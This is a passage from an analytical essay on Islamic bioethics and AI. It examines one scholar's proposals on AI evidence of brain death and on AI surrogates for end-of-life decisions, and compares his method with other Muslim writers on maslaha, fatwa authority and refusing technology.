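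Ahmad wants Islamic bioethicists to develop a doctrine he calls *computational bayyina*. It would set out when a machine's probabilistic output is sufficient, how much weight it carries and what allowance jurists must make for precaution. He proposes no threshold. Since jurists already treat withdrawal, organ removal and burial differently, a single threshold would probably not work for all three.

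### The moment of death and the soul

Islamic law ties the consequences of death, such as inheritance and the end of a marriage, to a specific moment. Ahmad imagines continuous monitoring that shows brief fluctuations at 11:00, no activity at 14:00, and a possible response at 17:00. If doctors certify a father's death at 14:00 and his son dies in a road accident at 16:00, the son inherits from the father. But if the father was still alive at 17:00, he inherits from the son.

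Jurists have dealt with uncertain times of death before. When relatives drown together and nobody knows who died first, the majority rule is that none of them inherits from the others. A judge can also declare a long-missing person dead from a chosen date. The law requires a date of death, and jurists can set one without knowing when the soul departed.

Ahmad says a consciousness score is not evidence about the soul. An AI system measures brain activity that accompanies consciousness, and researchers assume but have not shown that consciousness depends on or consists in that activity. The Quran (17:85) places the soul (ruh) beyond human knowledge. Ahmad asks developers to state openly that they measure correlates of consciousness, not consciousness itself.

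This is hard to reconcile with his argument from precaution. If death is the soul's departure and the score is no evidence about the soul, it is unclear why a score of 13% should count against declaring death. The difficulty is smaller for jurists who accept brain death, because many of them regard sensation and voluntary movement as signs of the soul. Padela and Rashid trace this idea to Ibn al-Qayyim, who wrote that a fetus grows like a plant before it receives a soul and has sensation and volition afterwards. For these jurists, evidence of awareness is indirect evidence of the soul. Traditional jurists would wait for the heart to stop regardless of the score.

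Ahmad's complaint about pace is easier to accept. The Council took two years to produce its fatwa, while he points to two notable consciousness-detection systems announced in October and November 2024 alone. He recommends that scholarly bodies set up permanent technical committees with access to AI researchers and neurologists. But not every fatwa needs frequent revision. The Council's ruling on donation depends on heartbeat and breathing, so a better consciousness detector would not change it.

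### Would the tools work on brain-dead patients?

Researchers built these systems mostly for patients with disorders of consciousness, such as the vegetative state, in which people breathe unaided and have sleep cycles. Ahmad acknowledges that brain death is a different condition. The gap is large enough to change what a score means, as some invented figures show. Suppose a test detects 90% of patients who are secretly aware and raises a false alarm in 10% of those who are not:

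- Among 1,000 unresponsive patients, of whom 250 are aware, the test flags 225 correctly and 75 wrongly. A flag is right 75% of the time.
- Among 1,000 patients who meet the criteria for brain death, of whom one is aware, it flags about one correctly and 100 wrongly. A flag is right about 1% of the time.

A model trained on the first group could therefore assign a 13% chance of awareness to a brain-dead patient whose true chance is tiny. Researchers would have to test the model on patients who meet the criteria for brain death before anyone bases a legal duty on that number.

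Ahmad also switches between "residual activity" and "awareness", which are different. Padela and Rashid note that many patients whom doctors correctly declare dead under the usual tests still have some EEG activity, or a working hypothalamus, the part of the brain that regulates hormones and temperature. Such activity is a problem for a law that requires the whole brain to have stopped, but it does not suggest that the patient can feel or think.

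The accepted bedside tests would not reach yaqin either, since no diagnostic test is right every time. They have a much better record than an 87% score, though. When the American Academy of Neurology reviewed its criteria in 2010, it found no published case of an adult who recovered brain function after doctors properly applied them. But doctors usually withdraw support or remove organs soon after the diagnosis, which leaves little time for a recovery to appear. The tests also do not check whether the brain has started to disintegrate, as the Fiqh Academy's 1986 ruling requires. If Ahmad's standard rules out the machine for lack of certainty, it also calls current hospital practice into question.

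### Predicting what a patient would want

The last part of Ahmad's argument concerns patients who are alive but cannot speak for themselves. Developers can adapt an LLM to a person's past medical choices, values and behaviour, and ask it what that person would want now. Such a system is called a patient preference predictor or, more loosely, an AI surrogate. Belanger (2025), in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, found that no hospital was using one yet and presented Ahmad as a researcher who hoped to change that. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, says more cautiously that he is exploring the idea, not recommending its use, and that refusing to use it may turn out to be right.

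Preference predictors come from a tradition of medical ethics in which the patient's own choice has the final say. In the brain death paper, Ahmad contrasts this with three Islamic duties. The guardian (*wali*) must protect the patient's welfare within the law, the physician holds a trust (*amana*) that does not depend on what the family wants, and a jurist advises in complex cases. Even an accurate prediction of the patient's preferences does not tell the guardian what Islamic law requires or what would serve the patient. The model also bears no *taklif* (religious and legal responsibility), and Ahmad fears that its recommendation will hide who made the decision, much as chatbots hide who is behind a religious ruling.

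This contrast is too sharp, because Ahmad himself, in an earlier paper, describes end-of-life decisions as the product of *shura*, consultation that includes the family, the physicians and the "patient's own preference" within an Islamic framework. Padela and Auda go further on organ donation. The Council requires the donor's own consent, and in their reading it expects relatives to report what the donor wanted rather than choose for themselves.

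Hadith also give weight to a patient's wishes. In one (Sahih al-Bukhari 4458), the Prophet Muhammad signalled to his family during his final illness not to put medicine in his mouth. They assumed this was a sick person's usual dislike of medicine and gave it to him anyway. When he recovered enough to speak, he rebuked them.

On a better account, the law limits the choices and the patient's wishes can decide among those that remain. Suppose a woman is dying after a stroke, and jurists would allow her doctors either to continue ventilation or to stop it. Her wish to avoid machines is then a good reason to stop, and a reliable prediction of that wish would help her guardian. If she had wanted a lethal injection, even a perfectly accurate prediction would make no difference. Some devout patients may want above all to do what the law requires, so a family with an accurate prediction of their wishes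 would still need to ask a jurist.

Supporters of these systems reply that human surrogates often guess wrongly. The brain death paper describes relatives' accuracy as near chance, while the fairness paper says it rarely exceeds 68%, citing a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. In that review, 68% was the overall average, not a ceiling, and it is well above the 50% expected by chance between two options. Relatives are wrong about a third of the time, which justifies looking for help, but a model has to be more than 68% accurate for the patients in question before it is useful to them.

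A model's average accuracy can hide which patients its errors affect. Ahmad uses the example of do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders, which tell staff not to restart a patient's heart. Black patients in the United States have fewer DNR orders than white patients, partly because of mistrust and partly because of different values. A developer who forced the model to recommend DNR equally often for both groups might override some patients' real wishes. A model could also preserve a preference the patient has since abandoned, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. He wants clinicians to review every recommendation, families to be able to challenge it, and hospitals to record who accepted it. Those records would partly address his concern about hidden responsibility.

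He is also wary of surrogates that talk like the patient, although he built a chatbot that talks like his father. A familiar voice might comfort a family but also push them towards a decision. He suggests this may be a reason to give such systems no human persona.

Finally, Ahmad argues that developers should penalise a wrong DNR recommendation more heavily than a wrong recommendation to resuscitate, because the first may lead to the death of a patient who wanted to live. If the first mistake is *k* times as bad as the second, and *p* is the probability that the patient would want a DNR order, the model should recommend one only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With *k* at 9, the threshold is 90%, and with *k* at 19 it is 95%. His sample message to a family reports a 90% probability that comfort care matches the patient's wishes, which would fall short of the 95% threshold. Developers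 cannot derive *k* from data about past patients. On Ahmad's account, the guardian and the physician would choose it for a Muslim patient, with a jurist's advice.

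## How does Ahmad's approach differ from that of other Muslim writers on AI?

Many Muslim writers on AI ethics start from the objectives of sharia (*maqasid*) and ask which of them a technology serves or endangers. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025), for example, describes earlier research that treats the objectives as a moral guide for developers. Stewardship of the earth (*khilafa*) is another common starting point. Ahmad builds on neither, and in his two 2026 papers he asks instead who handed down a religious teaching, what counts as proof, and which person must answer for a decision.

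Ahmad mentions welfare (*maslaha*) and trust (*amana*) in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* when he describes the duties of guardians and physicians. He also notes that a detector that delays declarations of death would work against the *maslaha* of making organs available. Someone reasoning from the objectives of Islamic law would probably begin with that conflict, since it sets one patient's life against another's. Ahmad gives it part of a sentence and returns to the question of proof. In his chatbot paper, *maslaha* appears only in the title of a work he cites.

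His essay on citizen scoring, the Salaam Gateway interview and the abstract of his Davis talk do not start from the objectives or stewardship either.

### Welfare, virtue and the objectives

Elmahjub (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, makes maslaha the main guide for judging AI. He defines it as an ethical state of affairs in harmony with God's will, and finds two readings of it in Islamic jurisprudence. On the utility-based reading, the right choice brings the most benefit, while on the duty-based reading other things count too. Suppose a government wants to train a diagnostic model on every citizen's medical records without asking. The plan would be right on the first reading if it saved enough lives, but could be wrong on the second because doctors promised confidentiality.

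Elmahjub concludes that Islamic jurisprudence can support building the infrastructure for AI to maximise utility, and can equally support rejecting utility as the only criterion. He therefore argues for a pluralist benchmark for judging AI, one that draws on more than the Western traditions that now dominate.

Raquib, Channa, Zubair and Qadir (2022) are more suspicious of utility than Ahmad is. They argue that nobody can add up all the consequences of a technology, and that any total would reflect the biases of whoever calculated it. In their account, the objectives of Islamic law supply the values, and virtues such as honesty and self-control enable people to act on them. They also use a classical ranking of benefits as essentials, needs or enhancements. Amaliah counts their proposal among the serious Muslim scholarship on AI.

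They apply this ranking to medical diagnosis. Saving a patient's life is essential, but doing it faster is an enhancement, so a hospital should not adopt an AI system for speed if the system endangers more lives than a human doctor would. The conclusion is sensible, but the ranking depends on how one describes the benefit. A faster diagnosis may save the life of a stroke patient, in which case speed is essential too.

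Raquib and colleagues also judge self-driving cars by their effect on virtue. They would count it as a loss that people no longer learned responsibility and empathy by driving, even if the cars prevented accidents. If protecting life were the only consideration, a car that reliably killed fewer people would be the better choice. A pedestrian might object to being put at risk so that drivers can develop morally. Qadir has also worked with Elmahjub on the crash dilemma that introduced Ahmad's Salaam Gateway interview. Their *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms* (2023) aims to bring an Islamic perspective to a debate they consider Eurocentric.

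Raquib answered Elmahjub's article in a *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023). In his reply, *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, Elmahjub lists four points at issue, including the interpretation of maslaha and the application of jurisprudence to AI. So writers who agree that maslaha should guide the judgment of AI still disagree about what it means.

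### Who may apply the norms?

Islam has no supreme legal authority to settle such disagreements. *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients*, which reasons from the objectives, acknowledges that jurists have given contradictory answers on some medical questions and says that the sacred sources must therefore be interpreted correctly. But the jurists disagree about which interpretation is correct.

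According to *General approaches to ethical reasoning in Islamic biomedical ethics discourse*, Muslims consider a fatwa (a jurist's legal opinion) essential for organ transplantation or abortion, but may discuss advance directives (instructions about a person's future treatment) on the basis of common Muslim beliefs. This supports Ahmad's decision to leave brain death to jurists. But some uses of a patient preference predictor may not need a jurist, because predicting what a patient would want serves a similar purpose to an advance directive.

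AbuTaleb and colleagues, writing for the Yaqeen Institute, are the most explicit about authority. They develop *fiqh al-muwazanat*, the jurisprudence of balancing, for cases where benefits and harms come together. It does not apply to anything Islamic law clearly forbids, and they warn nonspecialists not to draw conclusions from it on their own. A scholar who uses it must do five things:

- identify the objectives and legal maxims at stake
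- check whether the new technology really falls under an old legal category
- learn how the technology works in practice
- consider its long-term consequences
- decide which concerns come first

AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the method to fatwas, relying largely on old legal categories. Islamic law separates *naql*, passing on an established ruling, from *ifta*, issuing a ruling of one's own. Even a child can do the first by reading from a book. They let AI pass on settled knowledge but forbid it to issue fatwas independently or to apply general rules to someone's personal circumstances. They answer the objection that teachers and culture "program" human scholars too by saying that a scholar forms an intention, can explain the reasoning behind a ruling, and is personally liable for it.

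That reply rests on accountability, as does Ahmad's argument about chatbots, and it does not depend on the objectives. The practical advice on oversight and disclosure is also close to his. The main difference is that Ahmad wants chatbots to distinguish education from a fatwa but does not propose a ban on personal rulings.

Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, also says that only people with rigorous training and moral integrity should issue fatwas. But he is more concerned with what AI does to its users. He wants Muslims to pay less attention to how AI challenges the human mind and more to the heart (*qalb*), which in Islamic thought is where a person understands, makes moral judgments and turns to God. He also uses two legal tools, *maslaha mursala* (public interest where no text gives a ruling) and *sadd al-dhara'i* (blocking the means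 to harm).

Abdelnour concludes that AI cannot lead prayer because an imam needs intention, consciousness of God and humility, which a program lacks even if it recites perfectly. He also worries about *shirk*, treating something as a partner of God. He thinks a person who trusts an intelligent tool's answers as absolute moral guidance may come close to what al-Ghazali called hidden shirk, though using the tool is not itself shirk.

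A chatbot that graded every hadith, named the schools of law and was accountable to a board of jurists would meet most of Ahmad's demands, but Abdelnour could still object to how users relied on it. People can also rely too much on a charismatic preacher, so the danger of overreliance alone does not justify stricter rules for machines.

### May Muslims refuse a technology?

Chaudhary (2024) defends refusing AI most forcefully, in *The Future and the Artificial*. He says that in a good future with AI, individuals and communities can still refuse it without being disadvantaged. He objects to discussions that take AI's arrival for granted and leave people to negotiate "the terms of the surrender".

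Chaudhary argues from stories in the Quran, not from legal rules. Pharaoh's sorcerers made ropes and staffs look like living snakes, and the illusion helped keep a tyrant in power. Chaudhary thinks AI engineers similarly make lifeless things seem to act, while the computing infrastructure and human labour behind the effect stay out of sight. In the story of the golden calf, al-Samiri persuades the people to melt down their valuables and worship the result. Chaudhary compares this to companies turning humanity's art and writing into AI models that some people then venerate.

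These comparisons explain what he fears better than they identify which systems to refuse. Sorcery works by deceit, whereas a hospital can tell patients exactly what its software does. In the Quran's story, the sorcerers also recognise Moses's sign as genuine and believe (20:70), so the experts in illusion are the ones who can tell it from a real sign.

It is also hard to let people refuse AI without putting them at any disadvantage. A patient who declines an AI reading of a scan may have to wait for a radiologist, and someone has to pay to keep that radiologist available. Individual and collective refusal can conflict, because a town that keeps AI out of its only clinic takes the choice away from residents who want it. Sometimes an individual has nothing to decline, as with a citizen score calculated from data that others hold. Still, Chaudhary is correct that a right to refuse means little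 once the alternative has disappeared.

Amaliah calls the claim that AI is inevitable "the sales pitch of technocrats" and not God's decree. AbuTaleb and colleagues consider total disengagement unrealistic, but say that stewardship allows and sometimes requires abstention when the environmental harm outweighs the benefit. By their figures, a standard text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. Total energy demand comes from the number of prompts and the training of large models, so one person's abstention saves very little and the important decisions belong to institutions.

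Ahmad seldom discusses refusing to use AI. He mostly takes the technology as given and asks how much weight its output deserves. The exception is his discussion of AI surrogates, where he says that declining to use them may turn out to be right.

| Writer | What grounds the norms? | Who applies them? | May people refuse a technology outright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad | Evidence, scholarly transmission and personal responsibility | Jurists, with technical advisers | Rarely discussed, except for AI surrogates |
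| Elmahjub | Maslaha, as utility or as duty | More than one ethical tradition has a say | A duty can outweigh usefulness |
| Raquib and colleagues | The objectives, together with virtues | Designers, policymakers and users of good character | Yes, if it endangers an essential objective |
| Chaudhary | Revelation, especially the Quran's stories | Individuals and communities | Yes, and without disadvantage |
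| Abdelnour | The heart's moral judgment, public interest and blocking harm | Scholars for fatwas, believers for their own reliance on AI | Not AI as such, but some roles |
| AbuTaleb and colleagues | Clear rulings, then balancing guided by the objectives | Specialists in fiqh, with technical experts | Yes, if it is forbidden or the harm is greater |

Ahmad has not joined this debate directly. His two papers do not cite Elmahjub, Raquib, Chaudhary or AbuTaleb. The chatbot paper cites an Abdelnour on the theology of technology, but the first name, title and journal are different, so Ahmad may mean another work or have made an error.

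### Can the objectives justify opposite policies?

Mona Hamdy says in Arab News' *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate* that the objectives "align seamlessly with global technical standards" and that AI can usher in a "Platinum Islamic Age". Raquib and colleagues use the same objectives to criticise the commercial system that produces AI, so a ministry could find support in these writers for either speeding up a project or stopping it.

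In the Yaqeen paper, AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge that for many Muslims far from a scholar, the alternative to AI guidance is no guidance at all. Yet they class easier access as an enhancement, the lowest rank, because a delayed fatwa is usually an inconvenience while false guidance undermines religion. A convert in a town without a mosque could answer that having no guidance undermines religion too. If access counts as essential, the benefits and risks of AI guidance are much more closely balanced.

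AbuTaleb and colleagues defend the universal objectives but agree that they are "too broad" to regulate algorithms, so they narrow the objectives in steps. In their scheme, the protection of intellect could lead to a more specific objective that AI should support human moral reasoning and not replace it. That objective could then lead to a design rule that a chatbot must send personal religious questions to a qualified scholar.

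The steps let a critic see where the argument might go wrong, which is an improvement. But they could also lead from the protection of intellect to wider access to knowledge, and then to a rule that a chatbot should answer anyone at any hour. To choose between the two rules, scholars need to know what people do with the chatbot's answers and what they do when it gives none.

Another reply relies on the maxim that preventing harm comes before securing benefit. Taken literally, the maxim would forbid surgery, so jurists must also consider how likely and how serious the harm is. AbuTaleb and colleagues treat uncertainty unevenly. They put definite harms ahead of speculative benefits, but also let jurists restrict AI because of uncertain future harms. Participants at a 2021 conference in Lahore, which Raquib helped to convene, agreed on a fairer rule that gives certain or highly probable effects,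 good or bad, priority over supposed ones.

*Normative account of Islamic bioethics in end-of-life care* offers a more basic defence of broad principles, which is that Muslims need them in new situations, where sacred texts have a limited reach. More specific rules do not remove disagreement either, since jurists who reasoned about the signs of death still arrived at three positions on brain death. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks the objectives settle a policy by themselves, but it does not show that the objectives are useless.

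### What Ahmad's method can and cannot reach

Ahmad's method has the advantage of precision. In *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*, he points out that Muslim authorities admitted DNA evidence under conditions such as government-authorised laboratories, several independent analyses and limits on who may request a test. He expects any doctrine for AI evidence to need similar conditions. A hospital can check whether it has met such conditions far more easily than it can check whether it has protected the intellect.

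But rules of evidence apply only when someone has to establish a fact, and isnad matters only when someone passes on a teaching. Neither helps much with the case of low-paid workers who label training images, which Raquib and colleagues discuss, or with the dominance of a few American companies. AbuTaleb and colleagues respond to that dominance by calling for shared computing infrastructure in Muslim-majority societies. Ahmad's two papers contain no argument that leads to such a policy.

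His method also needs jurists to complete it, since he does not say what score would be enough to certify a death. However, fiqh already has some of what he needs on responsibility. AbuTaleb and colleagues set out the law of *daman*, or liability for harm, under which a direct causer (*mubashir*) is liable even if the act was permitted, while an indirect initiator (*mutasabbib*) is liable only if the act was impermissible and its link to the harm is firm.

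Suppose a surgeon removes organs after a faulty AI score, and the company knew it had never tested the system on such patients. The surgeon causes the harm directly and the company indirectly. Liability normally falls on the direct actor, unless the harm cannot reasonably be traced to that person. The company could therefore escape liability, although AbuTaleb and colleagues consider it wrong to knowingly expose people to foreseeable harm. Jurists would have to decide whether the surgeon had any real chance to discover the fault, which is a more manageable question than Ahmad's general worry that algorithms obscure responsibility.

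### Binding law or one source of insight?

Ahmad has also written about Confucian ethics in the essay "Benevolence Beyond Code". Benevolence, or *ren*, is the central Confucian virtue. Confucian teaching has no legal authority over a Muslim, so Ahmad turns to it for insight rather than a ruling. This raises the question of whether he treats Islam the same way.

He sometimes does so, as in the brain death paper, where he tells machine-learning researchers that Islam offers "a different epistemological framework" which challenges their assumptions. A researcher can learn from that without being Muslim. Elsewhere the same paper treats Islam as law, and a guardian has to ask what it requires regardless of what the patient would have preferred. Much of the chatbot paper instead describes how Muslims have understood authority and how technology is changing that.

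These uses are compatible if Ahmad keeps his audiences separate, and he mostly does. He goes too far when he says that the hard problem of consciousness represents the same gap in knowledge as *ghayb*, the unseen. The hard problem is the puzzle of why brain activity comes with any experience, and some philosophers expect a better theory to solve it. Ghayb is what God has placed beyond human perception, so Muslims do not expect research to uncover it. An atheist can accept that there is a hard problem while denying that ghayb exists. The comparison may help a secular engineer understand why Muslims are cautious about measuring the soul, but it gives the engineer no reason to share their belief.

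Other writers are clearer than Ahmad about the standing they claim for Islam. Elmahjub presents it as a contribution to a plural debate. Raquib and colleagues report the Lahore participants' view that it can provide a system for the welfare of all humanity. Ahmad's 2026 papers make neither claim and do not say what should happen when traditions conflict. If a Confucian argument favoured something that jurists forbid, a Muslim who considers fiqh binding would have to reject its conclusion, whereas a reader looking for insight could weigh the argument against the jurists' ruling.
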